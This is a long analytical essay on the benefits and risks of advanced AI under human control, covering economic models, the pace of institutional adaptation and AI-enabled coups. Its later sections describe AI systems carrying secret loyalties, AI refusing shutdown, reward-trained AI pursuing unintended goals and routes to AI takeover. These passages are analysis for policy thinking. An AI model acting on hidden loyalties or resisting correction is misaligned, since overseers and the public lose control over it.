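Here c is yearly consumption, with today's American average of about $40,000 set to 1. The curvature γ (gamma) determines how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. The constant ū determines how good life is compared with death, which scores zero. When γ is above 1, ū is also an upper limit on how good life can be, however much a person consumes.

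Jones bases ū on American estimates of the value of a life, around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times yearly consumption. This gives u = 6 + ln c if γ is 1 (log utility), and u = 7 − 1/c if γ is 2.

In his simplest case, each year of using AI raises consumption by g = 10% and carries a chance δ of ending humanity. Society should keep using it as long as

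δ · u(c) / (u′(c) · c) ≤ g

In Jones's model, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If the annual extinction risk, δ, is 1%, society should stop using AI when this value reaches 10. Under log utility (γ = 1) that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it takes only four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. If δ is 2%, society should not start using AI in either case. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

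A second version replaces the yearly danger with a single chance of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the death rate may also halve, which raises life expectancy to 200. The highest risk worth taking, δ*, is the one that makes the two futures equally good:

U(without AI) = (1 − δ*) · U(with AI)

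If there is no risk of extinction, AI multiplies total wellbeing by 1/(1 − δ*), so each of Jones's cut-offs, δ*, can be converted into a gain in wellbeing.

| Curvature (γ) | Cut-off, faster growth only | Cut-off, growth and half the death rate | Gain at zero risk, faster growth only | Gain at zero risk, growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 54% | 134% |
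| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 5% | 41% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2% | 36% |

With γ at 2, a fivefold increase in the growth rate with no extinction risk improves the future by about 5%. The gain is small partly because people also get rich in the baseline future without advanced AI, only more slowly. It is also small because even unlimited consumption from the first day would improve the future by only 8%. Under almost-log utility, unlimited consumption would make the future about 15 times as good. The value of great wealth therefore depends mostly on γ, which nobody has observed at levels of consumption that no society has reached. Jones prefers values above 1, because log utility (γ = 1) implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited consumption.

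A comparison with the present is easier to follow. Take someone with average American consumption, whose yearly wellbeing is 6 on either scale, and multiply that consumption by ten:

- under log utility, 6 + ln 10 ≈ 8.3, a gain of 38%
- under u = 7 − 1/c, 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, a gain of 15%

On the second scale, even unlimited consumption raises the value only to 7, a gain of 17%. Doubling the person's lifespan at the old level of consumption adds 100% if every year counts equally. The table shows a smaller gain from a lower death rate because Jones discounts later years there. For someone with 40 years left, ten times the consumption is worth about as much as 15 extra years of life under log utility, and about 6 under the more curved function. For people who are already comfortable, longer life would therefore outweigh riches well before medicine raised lifespans to 150.

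The curved function is unreliable far from the present, though. American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If consumption grew equally fast, u = 7 − 1/c gives an average American in 1870 a score of −11, meaning they would have been better off dead. That is absurd, and a formula so wrong about the past may also be wrong about the future. The formula also leaves out some of what Amodei hopes for, such as a cure for depression, which would make every year better without adding to anyone's consumption. The formula's limit on gains from consumption therefore doesn't apply to such a cure.

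### How the comparison changes for the poor

Money matters far more to people who have little of it. Someone who lives on $10,000 a year, a quarter of the American average, scores 3 on the curved scale. Ten times as much consumption raises the score to 6.6, a gain of 120%, which is more than the gain from doubling their lifespan. The two gains are equal for someone who lives on about $11,000 a year, and tenfold consumption is worth more to anyone who lives on less.

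Under log utility the threshold is much lower, and tenfold consumption beats a doubled lifespan only for people who consume less than about $1,000 a year. A person on $2,000 would gain 77% from tenfold consumption, but would gain more from a doubled lifespan. The curved function is unreliable at such low levels of consumption, because it gives a negative score to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700, a seventh of the American average. Many people live on less than that and plainly do not consider their lives worse than nothing.

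The very poor might reasonably put economic growth ahead of longer lives, while well-off retirees should want the reverse. Jones similarly concludes that people with low incomes would accept greater danger from AI to reach a much higher standard of living. In practice the two benefits overlap, because malaria and parasitic worms keep people poor as well as ill. Amodei expects that eliminating them would greatly raise productivity.

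### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom takes the argument for longer life furthest. In his simplest model, if AI carries no risk of death, people would live another 1,400 years instead of 40. But a year of life more than a thousand years from now may seem worth less than next year, and his later models account for this.

One way to give extra years less weight is to assume they bring diminishing returns, as extra money does. With the curvature of 0.26 that Bostrom takes from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40. Another way is to discount the future. At his middle rate of 3% a year, the value of a life is 1/(0.03 + m), where m is the yearly chance of dying. When that chance falls from 1/40 to 1/1,400, the value rises from about 18 to 33, or by 79%. More than a millennium of extra life then adds less value than doubling a lifespan would without discounting.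 The gain is still much bigger than 15% or 38%, and Bostrom would put it higher, since he expects life after superintelligence to also be better.

Bostrom's paper is mainly about when to launch advanced AI. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. For many settings, Bostrom finds that it is best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. The old and the sick should want an earlier date than the young and healthy, who are more likely to survive a delay.

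If AI could not kill everyone, this reason for waiting would disappear, and at the current death rate, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Immediate launch would still not necessarily be the right choice, because delay could also give governments time to prepare for engineered plagues or mass unemployment. Bostrom says his analysis leaves out other important factors that affect the best timing. One of his critics, Olle Häggström, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65. This is a serious objection to launching soon in the real world, but it has much less force against the claim that AI would be very good for people if it stayed under control.

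### What AI had delivered by late 2026

By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI could make original discoveries, but much less evidence that it could shorten the time from a discovery to a cure. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. In mathematics, an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane. Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), reports that a summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages. These results support Amodei's premise that AI can supply ingenuity.

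In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei expects biomedicine to bring AI's biggest humanitarian benefits, but writes that "we don't know exactly how AI will accelerate biomedical innovation". Unlike a mathematical proof, a new drug can need years of testing in people to see whether it is safe. Amodei says new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process.

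His timetable has not slipped. In October 2024 he said a world without most diseases was possible in 7 to 12 years, and in September 2026 he gave 5 to 10 years for curing most major diseases. Both ranges run from about 2031 to 2036. But at the usual pace, a drug that regulators approve in 2031 would have entered the approval process in 2023 or 2024, before AI could do much of a biologist's job. The early end of the range therefore depends on much faster approval.

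Drug trials and approval could become faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and trials can be smaller and quicker when a drug works very well. Amodei wants regulators to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests and to recruit fewer patients for comparison groups. Bostrom, however, thinks systems just short of AGI are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because treatments have to pass trials and then reach people all over the world. Human control makes some of this delay unavoidable, since people who keep the final say will presumably want to know whether a drug is safe before they take it.

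### The people who lose

An average can rise while many people become worse off. If AI halved the consumption of an ordinary American office worker, the worker would drop from 6 to 5 on the curved scale, a loss that equals the gain from unlimited consumption. Diminishing returns make the gains of the rich small relative to the losses of everyone else, so a society where a few people gain enormously and many lose modestly could easily be worse off on balance.

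But diminishing returns also mean that the winners could compensate the losers with little loss of their own wellbeing. Someone with ten times the average consumption could give the worker back everything lost to AI, and the giver's wellbeing would fall by less than 0.1%. Medicine might help the worker even more than money. If the worker's lifespan doubled, their total lifetime wellbeing would be two-thirds higher than before, even at half the old consumption. This assumes that the worker could get the treatment and still had some purpose in life. Amodei is fairly optimistic about access in rich countries. Mobile phones began as a luxury and soon became cheap, and he expects voters to demand treatments that improve their lives so much.

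Amodei's answer to lost income is progressive taxation, which he calls the natural response to a very large economy with very unequal incomes. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a good version, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He adds that fast growth should create the tax base to pay for this, including a basic income if the demand for labour falls permanently. Barak thinks a permanent underclass could not last in a democracy. He argues that few American politicians in either party are strict believers in free markets, that dislike of AI unites voters on both sides, and that a government that let AI impoverish most voters would have to do something about it.

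This reply is convincing about what a rich society could afford, but less so about what it would do, because it relies on voters keeping their power. Amodei himself points out that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for ordinary people, and that their influence may fade if that need disappears. In 2024 he saw no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy or peace as he expected it to advance health.

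## The view that ordinary institutions would cope

Amodei hopes that governments will tax and share the wealth from AI on a very large scale. A more modest view holds that nobody has to plan much in advance. Parliaments, courts, regulators, firms and unions adapted to electricity, cars and the internet, usually badly at first and then somewhat better, and on this view they would adapt to advanced AI the same way. They would make many small, reversible corrections without an overall plan, which political scientists call muddling through.

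People who hold this view accept that advanced AI could lead to problems such as mass unemployment or pervasive surveillance even if humans stay in control, but they expect such problems to provoke a response before they become permanent. Their claim is mainly about bad outcomes, so they need not expect a wonderful future.

### Lindblom's case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an official who had to set policy on inflation. In theory, the official would rank every relevant goal, such as full employment, reasonable profits and protection of small savings, then score every possible policy against the whole list. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem, because officials lack the time and information, and people disagree about the ranking.

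In practice, officials compare a handful of policies that differ only slightly from the current one. They may not know how much inflation a job is worth in general, but they can still judge whether to accept slightly higher prices this year to protect employment. They then watch what happens and adjust again. This takes little theory, because the last step gives a fair idea of what the next one will do. It also lets people agree on a policy when they disagree about its purpose. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals wanted to extend it because they favoured federal welfare programmes, and conservatives wanted to extend it because that would weaken union demands for private pensions.

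Because each official ignores many consequences, Lindblom relied on rivals to catch the mistakes. Almost every important interest has a watchdog, such as a ministry or a trade union, that protests when a policy hurts the people it represents. Lindblom thought these disputes would often account for society's values better than a single planner could. Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* lists this mutual adjustment as one of five assumptions behind the theory. Lindblom admitted that the method does not guarantee protection for every important value, and that officials may overlook an excellent policy because it is not a short step from the present one.

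Small corrections work only if people can see that something has gone wrong, can undo it, and can act before the damage is too large for small corrections to fix. On the first two conditions, *"Muddling Through"?*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Utah, recommends building measures of success into a programme from the start and keeping future options open.

The condition about speed is harder to meet through good management. If a harm doubles every year and a government takes three years to respond, the harm will be eight times as large by then. If it doubles every three months, it will be 4,096 times as large.

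In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), Yehezkel Dror objected that small policy changes are enough only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of solving them stay much the same. Advanced AI would plausibly change both the problems and the means.

### Why AI might change society slowly

The best-known argument that institutions would have time to adapt is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a normal technology can have major effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it can also be unpredictable.

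People who hold this view distinguish between invention, which produces new AI methods, innovation, which turns those methods into useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool throughout their work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden improvement in models need not suddenly change how lawyers work.

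Innovation is slow where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI system, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let them crash freely in order to learn. Tests can also mislead. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in testing, but it missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was meant to provide.

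Diffusion can take even longer. Electric power made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant changing how they trained workers and organised work. Organisations still take time to change their habits, even though anyone can open a new AI product within seconds of its release. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old now, but they show that many people can try a tool without relying on it much.

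If change arrives one industry at a time, regulators can learn from early failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence after a poor safety record, and the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. Workers would also have time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done so.

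They also discuss social media, where this went much less well. Algorithmic feeds spread quickly, regulators acted slowly, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds cause. Investigators can usually establish what failed in a car crash, but they can't establish why a teenager who spends five hours a day on a phone is lonely. Many of the problems the public worries AI will cause, such as weaker friendships and lazier thinking, are more like social media's problems than like car crashes, so they may not meet the condition that people can see the error.

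Narayanan and Kapoor do not promise a fair outcome either. Their essay excludes military AI, and they treat inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power as more important dangers than rogue AI. They want governments to strengthen safety nets and make society better able to absorb shocks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because a single leak or failure could then do enormous damage.

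### How the argument fared in 2026

AI methods advanced extremely fast in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay suggested that AI research might be getting stuck because too many researchers crowd around the same ideas. That suggestion looks less plausible now, but their main argument doesn't depend on it. They wrote that the argument would apply even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. It depends on whether products and working habits kept up with the methods.

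Software is a demanding test of this view, because it has few regulatory barriers and programmers adopted AI very quickly. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something customers can use. They think AI mostly speeds up the writing. In a later note, Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster. Reported job losses from AI also looked small, since New York employers blamed it for 46 of about 25,000 layoffs.

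So far, diffusion seems to have lagged well behind invention. Even *ai is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035.

But the lag is uneven. A hospital has to train staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on an AI system, but a criminal doesn't. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak expects AI to help defenders of computer systems more than attackers in the long run, but warns that attackers may adopt it earlier. He also points out that Congress and the courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, which they have to keep in check. Slow adoption on average is not very reassuring if the people who cause problems adopt AI faster than the people who correct them.

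The argument also depends on how capable AI becomes. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. If so, AI could also redesign the factory, retrain the managers and supervise other AIs, and the 40 years that electricity needed would be a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will move to whatever tasks remain, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. Part of their optimism therefore comes from doubts about how capable AI will become, not from confidence in institutions.

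Human control would preserve some delay even with very capable AI, as it does with new drugs, because somebody has to understand a proposal before approving it. Narayanan considers this bottleneck essential to staying in control, and fears that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a closed loop, could remove it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) therefore claims that AI is a normal technology unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

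Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that in their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote. This is useful evidence that AI could not yet improve AI on its own, but it may not hold for the next generation of models. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call for "dramatic institutional change", so they are not arguing that institutions would cope as they are. In medicine, for instance, they agree that clinical trials delay the benefits of AI, and they treat this as a reason to redesign drug testing.

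### Preparing for the next shock

Caleb Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), defends muddling through but doubts that institutions can do it at their usual pace. Watney runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. His title comes from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann on how humanity could survive nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. Von Neumann dismissed sweeping plans, such as banning the technologies or abolishing war, and could recommend only a long series of modest decisions.

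Watney's best argument against a master plan for AI is that experts often change their minds. Two or three years earlier, the consensus in AI safety was to include alignment research in a model's training data so the model would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is the opposite, because the same material can teach models how to evade safeguards. A law requiring the first approach would have locked in the mistake.

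Governments can move quickly after a shock. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, the United States had created NASA, the research agency DARPA and a large education programme. But governments took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Watney thinks regulators later overreacted and made nuclear power almost impossible to build for a generation. Since big changes come in bursts, he wants people to work out policies beforehand so that legislators don't have to improvise in a panic. He also wants an agency that investigates AI accidents, a reserve of engineers with security clearances, and about $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that assesses AI progress.

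These measures are cheap, and most would be useful however fast AI develops, but they may not be enough. Watney notes that people had about 25 years to build institutions for the nuclear age, and he expects them to have far less time with AI. Trial and error that used to take a decade may have to fit into a few years.

Preparing for a shock also helps less if no shock comes. Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will most likely be as a "hot mess", in which many failures add up and nobody can point to a single cause. Legislators would then have no single event, like the launch of Sputnik, to prompt them to act.

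### What happened in earlier transitions

Barak thinks voters in a democracy would not put up with a permanent underclass. He adds that policies to address the problem would be much better if governments planned them in advance instead of reacting to a backlash. Past economic shocks show how quickly governments have adopted such policies and who bore the losses in the meantime.

#### British industrialisation

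The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found in *Engels' Pause* that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, so wages fell by about 23% relative to output. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%. By these figures, wages in 1900 were still about 10% lower relative to output than in 1780.

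The repair therefore took about 60 years to begin. Workers bore the cost, while the owners of capital took a growing share of national income. Somebody who started work in 1790 would probably have died before wages caught up. Other historians have disputed the size of the pause, and Gregory Clark's wage series shows an earlier and larger rise. But a society can evidently get much richer for a long time while most of its workers gain little.

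Most of those workers could not vote, so Britain in this period doesn't test Barak's argument directly. The recovery also came mainly from investment rather than policy. In Allen's account, high profits paid for that investment, and wages rose once there was enough capital to go with the new technology. That mechanism helps workers only while new machines still need people to work with them.

#### The China trade shock

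American workers had the vote when Chinese imports surged in the 1990s and 2000s. In *The China Syndrome*, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to competition from these imports. They compared local areas that were more and less exposed to the imports. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, yearly wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Government payments rose by about $58 per person, including 23 cents from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress created for people who lose their jobs to trade.

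Growth in the imports levelled off around 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), a follow-up by the same economists, found that employment rates and incomes in the hardest-hit areas were still depressed in 2019. *Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors, found that the number of jobs in these areas did recover after 2010. However, most of the new jobs, often in low-paid services, went to young people and immigrants. Very few went to the former factory workers, many of whom did not recover from losing their jobs. Meanwhile, consumers across the country benefited from cheaper goods.

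#### Income support in the pandemic

The response to COVID-19 was much faster. On 27 March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, the United States passed a law that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and sent most adults $1,200. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three quarters of the unemployed workers who qualified for regular benefits could receive more than they had earned at work. By the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which counts government support as income, poverty fell from almost 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020, even though unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s.

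Taxpayers bore most of the cost through government debt. Consumers probably paid some of it through higher prices, though economists disagree about how much of the later inflation came from this spending. The support was temporary, and poverty was back at 12.4% in 2022, after most of it had ended.

#### What the differences suggest for AI

A rich country can replace lost wages within weeks, as the pandemic showed, but the China shock showed that it may choose not to, even when the people who lose out can vote. One likely reason is that the China shock hurt relatively few people. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) estimated that Chinese competition reduced US employment by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, less than 2% of all jobs. The pandemic threatened nearly everyone at once, and nobody could reasonably blame workers for losing their jobs.

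Barak's argument is about pain that affects most voters, so the China shock does not refute it. But AI might not cause that kind of pain, at least at first. If it replaced most office workers within two years, governments would probably act quickly. If it replaced translators, then illustrators, then junior accountants, each group would be small enough for the majority to ignore. This is a problem for the view of AI as normal technology, because the slow diffusion that gives institutions time to adapt also makes the people who lose work easier to neglect.

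Permanent support would also be harder to sustain than pandemic support. In 2020, people expected most workers to return to their jobs. A government that permanently replaced wages would need the money every year, and voters would need enough influence to maintain the payments even if their labour was no longer needed.

### What governments had done by late 2026

Governments were paying a lot of attention to AI by late 2026, but their international agreements bound almost nobody. On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to draw up a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but no country had to comply.

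The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was more specific. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call had no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

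Andy Burnham called for lasting human control over AI and planned to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks and risk disclosure. Business Quarter (2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham wanted international principles before a British law on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, where agreement can be slow. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before they agreed in November to start developing rules. They gave experts another two years to write a text and did not decide whether it would be binding. If the experts meet their deadline, the text alone will have taken about 15 years, nearly as long as the ban on atmospheric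 nuclear tests took.

Binding rules existed mainly below the global level. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 put strict requirements on high-risk uses, which take effect in stages. A 2025 California law required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them, and that existing rules for fields such as aviation apply whether or not a product contains AI. If they are right that most risks arise where people use AI, this patchwork of rules matters more than the lack of a global framework.

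Some of the patchwork looks like the small steps Lindblom described. In March 2025 New York added a box to its mass-layoff notices for employers to tick if AI was a cause. It cost almost nothing, and it may help officials see a problem sooner if employers answer honestly. But neither this change nor the European and Californian laws would replace anyone's wages.

### Would small corrections fail over decades of competition?

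*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues against muddling through, even under fairly hopeful assumptions. It supposes that AI improves gradually, that superintelligent systems are at least somewhat kind, that experiments on weaker systems help people control stronger ones, and that good defences stop any AI that tries to grow out of control. But it also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority governs the world. The author guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 very unrealistic.

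The reasoning resembles that of natural selection. People or AIs can easily copy and modify digital minds. Some of these minds will want to acquire as many resources as possible, and so will their copies. Everyone can coexist while the solar system still has unused resources. Once those run out, minds that use resources to protect slow and unproductive humans will be outcompeted by minds that don't. This could happen very quickly by human standards, because digital minds might live through thousands of years of cultural change in a few decades.

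The author compares the temptation to playing *Factorio*, a video game about building factories on an alien planet. The author tried hard not to harm the planet's native creatures, but the only known oil lay under one of their colonies. The author found oil elsewhere, which took much longer, and came to understand better how empires behave. A game proves very little, and the author presents the whole forecast as a moderately confident guess.

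If the forecast is right, none of the conditions for muddling through would hold. People might not notice the error, because each generation of AI might be only slightly less kind than the last. They could not reverse it once other minds had taken the resources, and the change would happen faster than any parliament could act.

The post ends with humans losing the final say, an outcome excluded by the assumption that humans stay in control. Its argument about competition still applies in a weaker form. Countries or companies that pause to let people check each decision might lose to those that let obedient AI act without waiting. The post's historical examples, which include the opium trade and the division of Africa among European powers, also involve powerful humans mistreating less powerful ones, so this kind of harm does not require a rogue AI.

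One commenter agreed with much of the post but defended muddling through as the least bad option. The commenter imagined somebody in 1712 who saw an early steam engine and tried to plan a good future for industrial civilisation. They might have foreseen trains, but not radio, nuclear weapons or the internet. The plan would have failed, and might have done great harm wherever anyone enforced it. A plan for AI would also need somebody powerful enough to carry it out, and the commenter feared that today's rulers would use that power to create an authoritarian future with no escape.

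This is a strong reply to any detailed plan for the far future. It does less to show that muddling through would work, which the reader did not claim. History is not very reassuring either, since Britain's corrections began after 60 years and humanity has only a few decades on the post's timeline.

There are options between correcting every mistake afterwards and planning everything beforehand. The post's author agreed in the discussion that people might reach lasting safeguards without a full plan. Narayanan, who is far less worried about AI, suggests regulating closed-loop self-improvement. A rule about that one process would be much narrower than a plan for civilisation, but governments would have to adopt it before the process began.

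## The view that most people would lose out even with humans in control

Small corrections depend on people being able to put pressure on a government. Voters can remove it, workers can strike, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. On a more pessimistic view, which Amodei partly shares, people have most of this influence because governments and employers need them, and they would lose it once AI could do their work. Most people could then end up worse off even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted.

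Most people could lose out in two ways even if humans stay in control of AI. A few people could use obedient AI to seize power. Or, without anyone seizing power, most people could gradually lose influence as economies, states and cultures stop depending on them.

### Why even dictators need other people

A dictator who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers to shoot, officials to draw up lists of names, and workers to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the protesters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a ruler replace all these people with machines that obey only the ruler. They mean AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as military planning and hacking, along with robots that can do a soldier's job.

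More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough if they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Military machines would have no such loyalty unless somebody built it in, and a plotter might need only a few battalions of them.

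The most obvious route to a coup is military AI built openly to obey the head of state. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can plausibly demand this. If the designers also tell the AI to follow the law but don't specify whether the law or the orders take priority, it may carry out an illegal order. Generals who would normally insist on careful testing may skip it if war seems close.

An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could have the company's own AI systems train the next generation to serve him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. If the army later bought one of those systems, it would secretly be working for him.

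If only a handful of people could use the best AI, a plotter among them might need neither kind of loyalty. The plotter could use the AI to break into military systems, or to design and build weapons in secret. The plotter could also avoid force, and use the AI to win elections, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively until no court or parliament could stop the plot.

All of these routes are harder if rival groups have AI of similar quality, since each group can help detect and resist attempts by the others. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and thinks a government might merge them into one national project for security reasons. The likelihood of a coup depends heavily on whether development becomes this concentrated, and governments could choose not to centralise it.

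### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into AI systems. Outside auditors would look for such loyalties, with access to the training data and the models' inner workings. Armies would use AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup. Companies would share their best systems with auditors, lawmakers and others, so that no small group had sole access.

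An already powerful leader could cancel some of these measures. But a president alone can't rewrite an AI company's terms of service, and people who benefit from shared access would object to losing it. Safeguards would also stop opportunists, who might never plan a coup but would seize power if it were easy. Since nobody yet knows who will have the chance to take power, even powerful people have a reason to agree to these limits now.

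Anthropic has adopted a version of the first safeguard. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company tells the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help with such a power grab, even if Anthropic asks it to, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

A critic writing for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, objects that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and that Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this. The objection is fair, because Anthropic trains Claude, and Claude's refusals restrain the company only while the company leaves them in place. They could still restrain a customer, or a lone executive who would need colleagues' help to retrain the model.

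This safeguard also conflicts somewhat with human control. An army of machines that judges which orders are lawful is safer than one that always obeys, but it makes a decision that used to belong to people. Forethought wants autonomous military AI to sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal, and admits that people may be reluctant to trust AI with that judgement. Requiring several officials to approve dangerous orders would avoid some of this problem, because people would still decide whether to refuse.

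### Would a human ruler be better than an AI ruler?

If safeguards fail, somebody could use AI to take over the world. Davidson leans, with much uncertainty, towards thinking this would be worse than a takeover by AI itself. The opposite view seems natural, since a human ruler would at least have human tastes.

Davidson starts by comparing how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AI for being honest and helpful. He therefore expects an AI system as capable as a person to behave better, on average, than a person picked at random.

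But neither ruler would be average. If we learn that somebody has seized power, we also learn something about their character. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in ten people who could stage a coup is ruthless, that half of the ruthless ones would do it, and that only one in fifty of the others would. The share of ruthless people among those who seize power is then

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

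So although only 10% of the candidates are ruthless, 74% of the people who take power are. Some of them may also be vengeful or sadistic, and could cause suffering that an indifferent AI would have no reason to cause.

The same reasoning counts against the AI, because a takeover would show that its training had failed. Davidson thinks a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human correction, and would be weaker evidence about whether the AI cared about people. An AI could want good things for humanity and still refuse to let anyone switch it off.

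The argument is weakest where it extrapolates from how developers train AI today. Davidson concedes that future systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks in which only success counts, and critics add that AI systems trained by reward often pursue goals their developers never intended. Possible AI values also vary more widely than human ones. An AI might fill the world with things that nobody values, whereas even a nasty dictator probably enjoys games and friendship, and would have less reason to hurt anyone once securely in power.

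A human ruler and an AI ruler would both be risky. An estimate that assumes humans stay in control includes only the human ruler, whose values would probably be much worse than the average person's.

Ruling out AI takeover also rules out human coups that end with a misaligned AI taking power for itself. Somebody who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that this could make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take over.

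### Losing influence without a coup

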